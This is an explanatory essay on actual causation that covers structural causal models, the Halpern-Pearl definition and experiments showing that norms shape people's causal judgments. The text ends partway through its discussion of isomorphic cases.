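# Is Actual Causation Subjective? Objective Dependence and the Role of Norms in Causal Judgment

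## What are actual causes and causal models?

Actual causation is the relation people assert when they say, after the fact, that one particular event caused another. When an arsonist lights a match and a building burns, the fire would not have happened without both the match and oxygen, yet nearly everyone calls the match the cause and treats the oxygen as a background condition. In *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013), the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock trace the difference to what people regard as normal, which includes oxygen in the air but not arson. They build this into their definition of actual causation, and several other theorists do something similar. Critics object that people disagree about what is normal, so whether the match caused the fire would depend on who is judging. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the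 way the fire depended on the match and the oxygen is objective, and anyone could in principle test it by removing one of them, while actual causation is a further relation that norms help to determine. Judging that answer requires an exact account of the dependence and of what a definition of actual causation adds to it.

"Smoking causes cancer" is a general claim, while "Jim's smoking caused his cancer" is about a particular case. The general claim can be true even if Jim never smoked, or if he smoked but his cancer came from asbestos. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the general relation type causality and thinks it is perhaps what scientists care about most. The relation in Jim's case is actual causation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Metaphysics of Causation* also lists as token causation and singular causation.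 Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, points out that claims of actual causation depend on how events played out. Before a girl throws a stone at a window, it may be hard to predict whether she will hit it, but afterwards it is easy to say that her throw broke the glass. Lawyers have worried about these claims for as long as philosophers have, because they matter for blame and liability in a way that general claims do not.

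### A model of a forest fire

The standard tool for stating these things exactly is the causal model, a set of variables together with equations that specify how the value of each depends on the others. Equations of this kind go back to the work of Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and Judea Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, turned them into the framework that most writers on actual causation now use. Halpern and Hitchcock (2018), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, introduce it with a forest that burns down after lightning strikes and an arsonist drops a match. Three variables describe what happened:

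- L is 1 if lightning strikes and 0 if it does not.
- M is 1 if the arsonist drops a lit match and 0 if she does not.
- FF is 1 if there is a forest fire and 0 if there is not.

A single further variable, U, stands for all the outside conditions that lead to the lightning and the arsonist's act, such as the weather and her state of mind, without modeling them in detail. Its value is a pair (i, j), where i determines whether lightning strikes and j determines whether the match drops. Variables like U, whose values come from outside the model, are exogenous, and variables whose values the equations determine are endogenous. A context is a setting of the exogenous variables. In the story, the context is (1, 1).

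The first two variables have trivial equations, L = i and M = j. The equation for the fire depends on how dry the wood is. If it is dry enough for either source alone to set it alight, the equation is FF = max(L, M), which Halpern and Hitchcock call the disjunctive model. If it is so wet that a fire needs both sources, the equation is FF = min(L, M), which they call the conjunctive model.

| L | M | FF = max(L, M), dry wood | FF = min(L, M), wet wood |
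|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The max equation means only that either source would have been enough to start a fire in the forest as it was that day, including its undergrowth, its dryness and the oxygen in the air. Neither equation is a law of nature, since lightning often strikes without starting a fire. To reason about the oxygen, we could give it its own variable. Which variables a model should contain is a serious question that comes up later.

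Formally, a causal model is a pair (S, F). S lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables and the values each may take. F assigns to each endogenous variable a function that returns its value, given the values of all the other variables. The examples here are all acyclic, meaning no variable influences itself through others. In an acyclic model, the context (the values of the exogenous variables) determines the value of every endogenous variable. One can first compute the variables that depend only on the exogenous variables, then those that depend on them, and so on.

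So far the equations only describe which values go together. They become causal through what they imply about interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding whatever normally determines it. To represent one, we replace the equation for that variable with the imposed value and leave the other equations alone. If a ranger stops the arsonist, for example, M = j becomes M = 0. In the dry forest, FF is now max(L, 0), which equals L, so the forest burns exactly if lightning strikes. In the wet forest, FF is min(L, 0), which is 0 whether or not lightning strikes. The usual notation puts the intervention in square brackets, so [M ← 0](FF = 1) means that there would be a fire if M were set to 0. A gust of wind that blew out the match would also count as an intervention, because all it takes is some independent process that overrides the usual causes of M.

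The equals sign in these equations works in one direction, like an assignment in a programming language. Suppose a campfire gets out of hand on a day with no lightning and no arsonist. This is an intervention that sets FF to 1, which removes the equation FF = max(L, M) and leaves L and M at 0. In ordinary algebra, FF = 1 would imply that L or M is 1. That inference fails here because starting a fire would not have caused lightning, even though lightning would have caused a fire. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, make the same point with a barometer, whose reading falls when air pressure drops, although pushing the reading up doesn't change the pressure.

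Y counterfactually depends on X, in a given context, if there are two values of X that would give different values of Y when set by intervention. The dependence structure of a situation is the whole pattern of what would happen under each possible intervention. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the "causal structure", and it is the part they hold to be objective.

### The but-for test and two ways it fails

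The obvious way to define actual causation is to equate it with dependence. David Hume suggested this in 1748, when he described a cause as something without which what followed it would never have existed. Courts use the same idea in the but-for test, under which an act caused an injury if the injury would not have occurred but for the act. In the notation above, X = x is a but-for cause of Y = y when both are actually true and [X ← x′](Y ≠ y) holds for some other value x′.

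In the wet forest, the fire needed both the lightning and the match, so the but-for test correctly counts each as a cause. In the dry forest, the lightning would have started the fire without the match, and the match would have started it without the lightning. So [M ← 0](FF = 1) and [L ← 0](FF = 1) are both true, and the test counts neither event as a cause, even though both are. Philosophers call this overdetermination.

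Preemption causes more trouble for the but-for test. Suppose an assassin poisons a victim's drink, and the victim drinks it and dies. If the assassin had not poisoned it, a backup assassin would have. Intuitively, the first assassin's poison caused the death, but the victim would have died without it. According to Hitchcock, people have known since at least 1925 that the but-for test fails in such cases. *Causes and Explanations* (Halpern and Pearl 2008) cites a legal example in which two fires advance on a house and the one that arrives first burns it down. Halpern and Pearl would call that fire the actual cause, and they say many juries would too, even though the other fire would certainly have destroyed the house.

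Four variables are enough for the poisoning:

- A is 1 if the assassin poisons the drink.
- R is 1 if the backup is ready to poison it if necessary.
- B is 1 if the backup does poison it.
- D is 1 if the victim dies.

The outside conditions are again a pair, (u₁, u₂), and the equations are A = u₁, R = u₂, B = (1 − A) × R and D = max(A, B). B equals 1 only when the backup is ready and the assassin has not acted. In the actual context, (1, 1), A = 1, R = 1, B = 0 and D = 1. If A is set to 0, B changes to 1 and D remains 1, so the death does not counterfactually depend on the poisoning that brought it about.

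In 1973 the philosopher David Lewis proposed a repair, which counts something as a cause if a chain of dependences links it to the effect, even when the effect doesn't depend on it directly. Suppose we add a variable for whether the assassin's poison is in the cup. The poison's being there depends on what the assassin did, and the death depends on the poison, since if it had somehow vanished after he poured it, the backup would already have stood down. The assassin therefore counts as a cause. But the rule also counts things that don't seem to be causes. In Hitchcock's counterexample, Suzy throws a rock at a window and Billy leaps up to block it. Billy's block depends on Suzy's throw, and the window's staying whole depends on Billy's block, so Lewis's rule implies that Suzy's throw caused the window to stay whole. The rule also fails to make the lightning a cause of the fire in the dry forest.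 However many steps we insert between the lightning and the fire, a link is missing, because the match was sufficient for the fire.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

The 2005 version of Halpern and Pearl's definition keeps the but-for test but changes the circumstances in which one applies it. An effect that doesn't depend on its cause in the actual circumstances may still depend on it under some contingency, such as the match not dropping. The difficulty is deciding which contingencies to allow. If every contingency is allowed, the backup also counts as a cause, because the death would depend on whether the backup is ready if the assassin stayed at home.

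Let X = x be the candidate cause and φ the effect. Then X = x is an actual cause of φ in a given model and context if three conditions hold.

- AC1: X = x and φ are both true in the actual context.
- AC2: there is a way to divide the endogenous variables into two sets, Z (which includes X) and W, and there are values x′ for X and w for W, such that
  - (a) [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ, and
  - (b) [X ← x, W′ ← w, Z′ ← z*] φ, for every subset W′ of W and every subset Z′ of Z, where z* stands for the values that the variables in Z actually had.
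- AC3: X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC1 excludes events that never happened. AC3 matters when the candidate cause is a conjunction of several events. Without it, dropping a match and sneezing would together count as a cause of the fire whenever dropping a match alone did.

AC2 is the substantive condition. Informally, Z contains the variables on the path from cause to effect, and W contains the rest. Part (a) applies the but-for test under a contingency, requiring that changing X removes the effect when the variables in W are set to w. Part (b) restricts which contingencies are allowed. With X at its actual value, the effect must still occur when any or all of the variables in W are set to w, even if any of the variables in Z are also returned to their actual values. This rules out contingencies that interfere with the process that actually produced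 the effect.

In the dry forest, we can show that the lightning was a cause by putting M in W and setting it to 0. With no match and no lightning, there is no fire, so (a) holds. With no match but the lightning left in place, there is a fire, so (b) holds. The same argument with the lightning and match swapped shows that the match is also a cause. The hypothetical situation that satisfies (a) is called the witness, because it shows that the candidate made a difference. Here, the witness is the situation with no lightning, no match and no fire.

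For the assassin, we choose Z = {A, D} and W = {R, B}, and hold R and B at their actual values, 1 and 0. If we then set A to 0, B stays at 0 because the intervention has replaced its equation, so D = max(0, 0) = 0 and the victim lives. This satisfies (a): given that the backup did not in fact poison the drink, the victim would have survived if the assassin had not poisoned it either. Part (b) also holds, because W takes only its actual values, so setting A back to 1 restores the actual outcome. A = 1 is therefore an actual cause of D = 1.

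The witness here is odd because the backup is ready and the assassin has done nothing, yet the backup does not act, contrary to the third equation. Interventions permit this because they can override any equation. There is also a less odd witness, in which R is 0 and nobody was standing by. A single cause can have several witnesses, which matters in theories that rank hypothetical situations by how normal they are.

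By contrast, neither B = 1 nor R = 1 is a cause of the death. B = 1 fails AC1 because the backup never poisoned the drink. R = 1 passes AC1, since she was ready. Because D is 1 whenever A is 1, the death can depend on R only if A is 0, so we put A into W with the value 0. Setting R to 0 then gives B = 0 and D = 0, so (a) holds. But (b) requires the victim to die when R is 1, A is 0 and B is reset to its actual value of 0. In that case D = max(0, 0) = 0, and he survives. R = 1 still fails if we also put B into W, because the victim survives in (b) if B is set to 0 and dies in (a) if B is set to 1. It fails because the backup's readiness could have killed him only through poison she put in the drink, and she put none in.

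This result depends on including the variable B. Without B, the equation for the death becomes D = max(A, R), which has the same form as the dry-forest equation, and the backup's readiness would count as a cause along with the poisoning. Halpern and Pearl accept that their verdicts are always relative to a model. They consider this an advantage because it shifts the argument to whether the model represents the situation well, which lawyers already argue about.

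Halpern later modified the definition so that the variables in W may be held only at their actual values, which makes part (b) unnecessary. The assassin is still a cause, because his case only required holding variables at their actual values. In the dry forest, though, the lightning and the match are now a cause only together, and each is part of that cause.

*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) shows that existing definitions still conflict on standard cases. In one, a switch sends current through one of two circuits, either of which lights the same lamp. Intuitively, the position of the switch did not cause the lamp to light, because it would have lit either way. But if we hold the idle circuit at its actual value, off, and flip the switch, the lamp goes dark, so the switch is a cause under the Halpern-Pearl definitions. Lee and Bareinboim propose a definition that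 does not count the switch as a cause but still counts preempting causes like the assassin. Their definition uses only the causal model, so better use of the equations may settle many of the disputed cases without any appeal to norms.

All these definitions start from a model that already contains causal information, which can look circular. Halpern and Pearl reply that they are not trying to reduce causation to something non-causal. They use general knowledge of what affects what, such as the equations of physics, to answer questions about single events. The equation FF = max(L, M) determines what would happen under every intervention on the lightning and the match, but not whether there was a fire or what caused it. Adding that lightning struck, the match dropped and the forest burned still doesn't settle the cause. Given those facts and the same dry-forest model, the but-for test yields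 no cause, the 2005 definition yields two, and the modified definition yields one cause with two parts. When a fire needs both a match and oxygen, the equation has the same form as in the wet forest, Fire = min(Match, Oxygen), and is symmetric in the two variables. Each is a but-for cause and satisfies every version of the definition, so nothing in the model favors calling the match the cause.

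## Do people's causal judgments depend on norms?

Causal selection means singling out one or a few of the many things on which an effect depended, as when someone calls the match, but not the oxygen, the cause of a fire. Psychologists have had evidence since at least 1986 that it depends partly on statistical norms (what usually happens). Prescriptive norms (what morality, the law or a social rule requires) and standards of proper functioning (how a heart or an engine ought to work) also affect it. Experimenters test all three in much the same way. They write a short story in which two events contribute equally to an outcome but one of them breaks a norm, then ask people how far they agree that that event caused the outcome.

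### The pens, the drug and the wires

Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser published the best-known of these stories in 2008. A receptionist in a philosophy department keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors have to buy their own. Both groups take pens anyway, although the receptionist keeps emailing reminders of the rule. One day, Professor Smith and an assistant meet at the desk and each take a pen. Later the receptionist has to write down an important message, and there are no pens left.

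Knobe and Fraser asked some readers whether Professor Smith caused the problem and others whether the assistant did, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The professor's average was 5.2 and the assistant's was 2.8. Readers who rated the assistant tended to disagree even though they didn't have to choose between the two people. Yet the receptionist would have had a pen if either of them had left one behind, so the equation, Problem = min(Professor, Assistant), has the same form as the one for the wet forest.

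Professors differ from assistants in other ways, and readers might dislike professors. *Normality and actual causal strength* (Icard, Kominsky and Knobe, 2017) describes two follow-ups that bear on this. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe rewrote the opening so that both groups were allowed to take pens, and readers became significantly less inclined to say that the professor caused the problem. In Roxborough and Cumby's version, professors always take pens, against the rules, while assistants never do, though they are allowed to. The assistant who takes a pen is now doing something unusual, but readers still tended to name the professor, not the assistant, as the cause.

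Perhaps blaming Smith affects readers' answers about causes. Hitchcock and Knobe (2009), in *Cause and Norm*, wrote two stories to separate breaking a norm from deserving blame. They gave the stories to 3,422 people, 327 of whom were philosophy professors or had doctorates in philosophy.

In the drug story, an intern wants to treat a patient's kidney problems with a new drug and needs two signatures. The pharmacist, who only has to confirm that the hospital has enough of the drug, checks and signs. The attending doctor knows that the drug can have dangerous side effects and that hospital policy forbids this use of it, but signs anyway. The patient recovers at once and suffers no harm. On the same kind of 7-point scale, people's average agreement was 3.9 with the statement that the doctor's decision caused the recovery, and 2.5 with the same statement about the pharmacist. The outcome was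 good, so a wish to blame the doctor for it can't explain the gap. But 3.9 is slightly below the middle of the scale, so on average people still rejected the statement about the doctor, though less firmly than the one about the pharmacist.

The machine story has no people in it. A machine short-circuits if a black wire and a red wire touch its battery at the same time, but not if only one does. Only the black wire is supposed to touch the battery. One day both do, and the machine short-circuits. The averages were 4.9 for the red wire and 2.7 for the black one. People can't seriously blame a wire, and the only norm in the story concerns proper functioning.

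The philosophers' answers showed the same pattern in both stories. Hitchcock and Knobe take this as further evidence against confusion, since philosophers are practiced at distinguishing causes from other things. But they report the same pair of averages for the philosophers in both stories, with very different test statistics, so one pair is probably a misprint and the full-sample figures are safer to rely on.

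Norms also matter when the candidate causes are things people failed to do. Hitchcock and Knobe discuss an earlier experiment by Knobe in which Lauren's job in a factory is to oil the machines, and Jane's is not. Lauren forgets to oil a machine and it breaks down, though it would have kept running if either of them had oiled it. On a scale from 0 to 6, people rated Lauren 3.34 as the cause of the breakdown and Jane 0.37. Without some distinction like this, everyone who failed to oil the machine would count equally as a cause of the breakdown.

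In these stories the author supplies the norm, so everyone who reads a given version gets the same one. Cushman, Knobe and Sinnott-Armstrong (2008) instead used abortion and euthanasia, subjects on which readers have their own moral views. People with opposing views made correspondingly opposing causal judgments about those who performed the acts. Supporters and opponents of abortion, for example, disagreed about acts meant to bring about the death of a fetus. This is the most telling of the early results on subjectivity, because two people can read the same description, agree about everything that happened, and still disagree about causes. However, nobody can assign people at random to a view on abortion, so the two groups may have differed in other respects. The judgments were also, according to the paper's title, about doing and allowing, which is close to causing but not quite the same.

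### When breaking a norm makes an event less of a cause

In all of the stories so far, the outcome needed both events. In such cases people give a higher rating to the event that breaks a norm, which Icard and colleagues call abnormal inflation. Kominsky and colleagues had found in 2015 that people also give the other event a lower rating, an effect called supersession. In one of their stories, Alex tosses a fair coin and rolls two dice, and wins if the coin lands heads and the dice total more than 2. In another version, the dice must total more than 11. He gets heads and rolls a 12 in both versions. People were less inclined to say that he won because of the coin when the roll he needed was unlikely. Supersession disappears if the rules let Alex win with either the coin or the dice.

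Prescriptive norms produce the same pattern. Kominsky and colleagues described a motion detector that goes off when two people are in a room at once. Suzy and Billy walk in together and set it off. People rated Suzy as less of a cause if Billy was breaking a rule by being there. If one person was enough to trigger the detector, Billy's rule-breaking did not affect Suzy's rating.

Icard and colleagues proposed a single measure of causal strength to cover these effects. Suppose that C and A both happened and E followed. To judge whether C caused E, a person imagines the situation many times. In each round, C happens with probability P(C), which reflects how readily she imagines C. Icard and colleagues assume that this depends on how normal C is, taking frequency and rightness together. Her next step depends on whether she imagined C.

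- If C is absent, she checks whether it was necessary. She leaves A as it actually was and sees whether E fails to happen.
- If C is present, she checks whether it was sufficient. She lets A happen or not, with probability P(A), and sees whether E still happens.

The strength of C is the proportion of rounds in which the check succeeds, which over many rounds approaches

strength = (1 − P(C)) × necessity + P(C) × sufficiency.

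When the effect needs both events, removing C always removes E, so C's necessity is 1. Its sufficiency is P(A), because C produces E only if A also occurs. The strength is therefore P(C)P(A) − P(C) + 1. When either event is enough, C's necessity is 0, because A would have produced E anyway, and its sufficiency is 1. The strength is therefore P(C).

In the motion detector case, suppose people imagine someone entering the room with probability 0.8 if the rules permit it and 0.2 if they forbid it. Suzy always has permission. If the detector needs two people and Billy has permission too, his strength is 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.8 + 1 = 0.84. If he doesn't have permission, it is 0.2 × 0.8 − 0.2 + 1 = 0.96.

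| | Detector needs both: Billy | Detector needs both: Suzy | One is enough: Billy | One is enough: Suzy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billy may enter | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Billy may not enter | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.80 |

The first column shows inflation and the second shows supersession. The last column shows that supersession disappears when one person is enough. Older measures do not capture all three patterns. For example, the difference that C makes to the probability of E equals P(A) when both events are necessary. This measure gives supersession but no inflation, because it does not depend on P(C).

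The third column gives a new prediction, that Billy should seem *less* of a cause when he breaks the rule if either person is enough to set off the detector. Icard and colleagues call this abnormal deflation, and they ran two experiments to look for it. Each experiment used four stories, and each person read one version of one story. The first experiment, which included the motion detector story, used prescriptive norms and kept data from 426 people. The second used statistical norms and kept data from 370. The ratings are averages on a 7-point scale.

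| | Event breaks a norm | Event keeps to the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive norm, both events needed | 5.61 | 3.37 |
| Prescriptive norm, one is enough | 3.25 | 4.18 |
| Statistical norm, both events needed | 5.58 | 4.58 |
| Statistical norm, one is enough | 3.89 | 4.67 |

The effect reversed direction for both kinds of norm, as the measure implies, but the sizes of the changes fit the measure less well. Lowering P(C) by d lowers the strength by d when one event is enough, but raises it by only d × (1 − P(A)) when both are needed, so deflation should be at least as large as inflation. With prescriptive norms, inflation was 2.24 points and deflation 0.93. With statistical norms they were closer, at 1.00 and 0.78. Equal changes in the measure need not produce equal changes in ratings, and Icard and colleagues make claims only about directions. Still, inflation exceeded deflation mainly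 where somebody did something wrong, as one would expect if blame has a separate effect on ratings. Icard and colleagues allow for such an effect. Inflation was smallest in the one story with a good outcome, and they suggest that people may be reluctant to credit good results to someone who behaved badly.

Since inflation equals d × (1 − P(A)), it should be larger when the other event also breaks a norm. If Suzy's presence breaks the rules in the two-person case, Billy's strength rises from 0.36 when he has permission to 0.84 when he doesn't. That is a rise of 0.48, compared with 0.12 when Suzy's presence is allowed. Knobe and Icard, with colleagues, tested this prediction on 1,008 people and found the larger inflation.

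### Four explanations of the effect

By 2022 there was little disagreement that norms influence causal judgments. Kirfel and Phillips (2022) write in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance* that the discussion had moved on to why they do.

Hitchcock and Knobe argue that norms guide which alternatives people imagine. Readers of the pen story easily picture the professor leaving the pens alone, see that the problem would then not have arisen, and call him a cause. They hardly consider the assistant doing the same. Some support comes from experiments that never mention causes. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky told people about a Mr. Jones, who was on his way home when a truck driver killed him. Some read that he had left work early, others that he had taken an unusual scenic route. When asked to complete the family's "if only" thoughts, both groups mostly changed the unusual detail back to the usual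 one. The first group wished he had left at his regular time, and the second wished he had taken his regular road. Phillips, Luguri and Knobe (2015), in *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, extend the idea to other judgments that morality seems to affect, such as whether someone acted freely or intentionally. They propose that morality affects all these judgments by influencing which possibilities seem relevant.

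A second answer is that norms are part of the ordinary concept of a cause. In *Person as Scientist, Person as Moralist*, Knobe argues that moral considerations are part of the basic abilities people use to understand the world and do not merely interfere with them. Livengood, Sytsma and Rose, in *Following the FAD*, defend a more specific version, the responsibility view, on which saying that someone caused an outcome is much like saying that she is responsible for it. In one of their cases, a computer system crashes because two employees are logged in at once, one with permission and one without. They use experiments on variations of this case to argue that theories of causation should drop typicality and keep only norms about what people are allowed to do. That is hard to reconcile with the dice and with the second of Icard and colleagues' experiments, where nobody broke a rule and unusualness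 alone affected causal judgments.

The boundary between these two answers is not sharp. McDonald's *Norms in Actual Causation* lists Hitchcock and Knobe among those who think the concept itself is normative, while other reviewers put them with the theorists of imagined alternatives. If people always consult norms in choosing alternatives, their ratings would look the same whether norms are part of what they mean by "cause" or only part of how they work out the answer.

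Mark Alicke explains the effect as a mistake. In his view, people who see someone misbehave want to blame him, and they exaggerate his causal role to justify the blame. In a 1992 experiment, Alicke described a driver who collides with another car while speeding home to hide either an anniversary present for his parents or a vial of cocaine. People rated the driver as more of a cause in the cocaine version. But Justin Sytsma later found that readers also think the driver hiding cocaine is a worse driver, which would be relevant to responsibility for a crash, so the experiment does not clearly show bias.

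Finally, people may be answering a different question from the one the experimenters intended. Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann argue that "Did he cause the accident?" can mean either "Did he bring it about?" or "Is he accountable for it?" When someone in a story breaks a rule, readers tend to take the question in the second sense. On this view, the experiments are evidence of how people interpret the word "cause", but they don't show whether norms affect people's causal thinking.

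### Green caps and falling bottles

Two lines of recent evidence support different answers. Güver and Kneer (2025), in *Causation, Norms, and Cognitive Bias*, found that even norms unrelated to the outcome affect people's causal judgments. In their main story, Mark is smoking at a music festival when Lauren, who runs the special effects, fires colored powder over the crowd. Neither knows the powder can burn. Mark's cigarette ignites it, and several people are hurt. One version includes no rules. In another, the festival bans smoking. In a third, it bans going topless, and Mark is wearing only underwear. In the last, the organizers want everyone to wear a green cap to break a world record, and Mark doesn't wear one, though he had agreed to.

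In the first experiment, 195 people each read one version. They rated Mark as more of a cause than in the version without rules, by 1.01 standard deviations if he ignored the smoking ban, 0.63 if he broke the dress code and 0.45 if he refused the cap. They were no more likely to think he had known about or wanted the injuries. Güver and Kneer found similar effects with two other accidents, in five experiments with 2,688 people altogether. In two of the experiments, before telling some participants about the accident, they asked them whether Mark could have foreseen injuries. Breaking an irrelevant rule made no significant difference to those answers, but it still raised his causal rating afterwards.

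This is awkward for the responsibility view, since refusing a cap doesn't make anyone more responsible for a fire. It is also awkward for the idea that people imagine the norm-breaker behaving properly, since the powder would have caught fire even if Mark had put the cap on. Güver and Kneer favor the blame explanation, partly because the effect of the rules on causal ratings was no longer statistically significant once they took account of how much people blamed Mark. This evidence is weaker than it looks, since people may have blamed Mark more because they already saw him as more of a cause. Güver and Kneer also call their evidence against the imagined-alternatives view preliminary, since they did not ask what people thought would have happened if Mark had followed the rules. People who find it odd to see a man at a concert in his underwear might imagine him not being there at all, in which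 case there would be no cigarette to ignite the powder.

Güver and Kneer then showed 287 other people the version without rules side by side with one of the others. The dress code and the cap had almost no effect (0.09 and 0.04 standard deviations), and large majorities rated Mark identically in both versions. The smoking ban still made a difference of 0.70 standard deviations, and only about one person in three gave identical ratings. So on reflection, most people don't let an irrelevant rule affect their judgments, but most still let a relevant one do so. A defender of the blame explanation has to say that some biases persist after reflection, as some framing effects do. Samland and Waldmann face a different difficulty, because participants answered one question about two men on the same page, and it's not obvious why they would hear it in two senses.

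The imagined-alternatives view does better in cases that blame cannot explain. When one person is enough to set off the detector, Billy is just as much at fault for breaking the rule, yet people rate him as less of a cause. Blame and accountability should both raise his rating. Henne, O'Neill and colleagues (2021), in *Norms Affect Prospective Causal Judgments*, also found the effect in four experiments with videos. People judged what *would* cause an outcome that had not happened yet, so there was no harm to blame anyone for when they answered.

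O'Neill, Henne and colleagues (2025), in *Norms moderate causal judgments in cases of double prevention*, varied only the normality of an event that was about to happen but was prevented. In a crowded bar, Mike accidentally knocks a bottle. Jack is about to catch it when Peter pushes him, and the bottle falls and spills. The spill depends on both Mike and Peter, but people usually give Mike the higher causal rating. In one version Jack is a skilled juggler with the bottle within easy reach, and in another he is slow and can barely reach it. If people imagine alternatives in proportion to how normal they are, they will imagine the catch more often when Jack is skilled, and Peter's push should then seem more important.

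The ratings of 626 participants followed this pattern. On a scale from 0 to 1, Mike's rating was 0.80 and Peter's 0.53 when Jack was clumsy, and 0.69 and 0.60 when Jack was skilled. But changing Jack's skill may also change the facts, since a clumsy man might have dropped the bottle anyway. A story from the second experiment is less open to this objection. James gets tired after a morning of paperwork and orders a coffee, not knowing that the barista has given him decaf. The story varies only in whether he drinks coffee every day or hardly ever. Across five such stories and 2,086 participants, when the missing remedy was routine, the barista and his counterparts averaged 0.82 and the paperwork and its counterparts 0.67. When the remedy was unusual, the averages were 0.71 and 0.73. The evidence for the shift was only moderate, and the stories differed a good deal.

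O'Neill and colleagues fitted two models of how people imagine alternatives, Icard and colleagues' measure and a rival by Tadeg Quillien, to people's ratings of the bar story. Each accounted for about 36 percent of the variation in the ratings. But Icard and colleagues' measure fit the data only if people imagined the clumsy Jack's attempt almost as often as the skilled Jack's (0.93 against 0.96), which makes it a poor explanation of why the ratings changed. In Quillien's model the figures were 0.74 and 0.95, and it predicted the ratings somewhat better. The general idea that people weigh alternatives by how normal they are has more support than any particular formula for it.

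Blame does not explain why Billy's rating drops when one person is enough, and the green cap is hard to explain by imagined alternatives. Most plausibly, both blame and imagined alternatives affect the ratings, with blame adding to them in stories about misconduct.

The central pattern also follows from a formal model of what is useful to tell someone, in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025). A speaker, Alice, chooses which of two causes to mention to a listener, Bob, who may later want to change the outcome, but she doesn't know exactly what decisions he will face. Her best choice is the abnormal cause when the effect needs both and the normal one when either is enough. As a rough illustration, suppose one factor is present nine times in ten and the other one time in ten. If the effect needs both, controlling the rare factor decides the outcome whenever the common one is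 present, which is nine times in ten, while controlling the common factor matters only one time in ten. If either is enough, these numbers swap. Alice's choice matches the experimental results without any appeal to blame, but it concerns which cause is worth mentioning, and the other could be just as much a cause.

### Children and the limits of the samples

If the effect began as a moral reaction, young children might show it first in moral stories. In 2016, Samland and colleagues gave five-year-olds and adults a version of the pen story in which bears may take pens and hedgehogs may not. A bear and a hedgehog take five pens each, and none are left. Both age groups tended to name the hedgehog as the cause of the problem. The children did so even when the hedgehog didn't know the rule, whereas the adults took its ignorance into account. Kirfel and Phillips likewise found that adults do not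 rate someone who breaks a norm unknowingly as more of a cause. This result fits most of the explanations equally well, because an ignorant rule-breaker deserves less blame and his behavior may also seem less abnormal.

Ozdemir and Walker (2025), in *Does normality influence children's causal selections?*, used tasks with no moral element. They showed 96 children aged five to seven, and 179 adults, two objects of differing reliability that together produced a result or together failed to. In the first experiment, the objects were stars that spin on top of a music box. One kind of box plays only if both stars spin, and the other plays if at least one does. Adults chose the abnormal event 78 percent of the time when the result needed both, and the normal one 79 percent of the time when either was enough. Of the 32 children, 31 chose the normal event with both kinds of box. The second experiment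 gave much the same result. In the third, fans pushed balls that knocked another ball towards a goal, so the children could see how everything worked. In this experiment, children chose the abnormal event 43 percent of the time when both were needed and 6 percent of the time when one was enough. The difference was significant, but the groups were small, and 43 percent is no better than chance.

So the reaction to broken rules may come first, although by this age children can also respond to unusualness when no rule is involved, at least if the mechanism is visible. In the first experiment, 24 of 36 children initially answered "both", and many did in the other two. Ozdemir and Walker agreed that this was technically correct and then asked the children to pick one.

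Icard and colleagues, Güver and Kneer, O'Neill and colleagues, and Ozdemir and Walker all recruited their participants in the United States. Güver and Kneer call for similar experiments in other cultures and languages, noting that cross-cultural studies of other ordinary concepts have found surprising agreement in some cases and large differences in others. What counts as breaking a norm varies from place to place, but these experiments can't show whether norms affect people's causal judgments in the same way everywhere.

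### From judging causes to being a cause

John Stuart Mill and David Lewis, two prominent philosophers, held views similar to the children's first answer. Mill held that the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it, and that, philosophically, we have no right to call one of them alone the cause. Lewis knew that people pick out some causes and ignore others, and wrote, "I have nothing to say about these principles of invidious discrimination." Either of them could accept every number above. They would say that the assistant caused the receptionist's problem as much as the professor did, and that the ratings show which causes people care about.

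People's judgments about cases like the assassin and his backup are a large part of the evidence that theorists use to choose between definitions of actual causation. It would be odd to rely on these judgments when the case involves poison but ignore them when it involves pens. The moon illusion is different. People see the moon as larger near the horizon, but astronomers don't revise its diameter, because they can measure it without asking anyone how big it looks. Livengood and colleagues make agreement with ordinary causal judgments an explicit test of a theory, and argue that Halpern and Hitchcock's theory is meant to pass it. McDonald accepts that norms shape these judgments, and perhaps even that norms are part of the ordinary concept of causation, but denies that causation itself must therefore depend on norms.

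## How do theories build normality into actual causation?

Experiments show that norms affect what people say about causes, but theorists had another reason to include norms in the definition of actual causation. Some pairs of stories have the same equations and the same values, yet most people find a cause in one and not in the other. A definition that uses only the equations and values therefore can't match both judgments. Halpern and Hitchcock call this the problem of isomorphism. They also describe a problem of disagreement, where people accept the same equations for a single story but judge its causes differently.

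### Same equations, different verdicts

The simplest pair uses a story by Eric Hiddleston. An assassin has a lethal poison but decides at the last minute not to put it in the victim's coffee. A bodyguard adds an antidote, which would have neutralized the poison if there had been any. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, finds it very odd to say that the antidote prevented a death, because the victim's life was never at risk.

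Three variables describe the story:

- N is 1 if there is no poison in the coffee and 0 if there is.
- G is 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote and 0 if he does not.
- S is 1 if the victim survives and 0 if he dies.

The victim survives if there is no poison or if there is an antidote, so S = max(N, G). This has the same form as the dry-forest equation, FF = max(L, M), and in both stories every variable has the value 1. The 2005 Halpern-Pearl definition therefore counts the antidote as a cause of survival, as it counts the match as a cause of the fire, because survival would have depended on the antidote if there had been poison. Halpern's modified definition also treats the two stories alike. It makes the antidote and the absence of poison a joint cause of survival, and the match and the lightning a joint cause of the fire.

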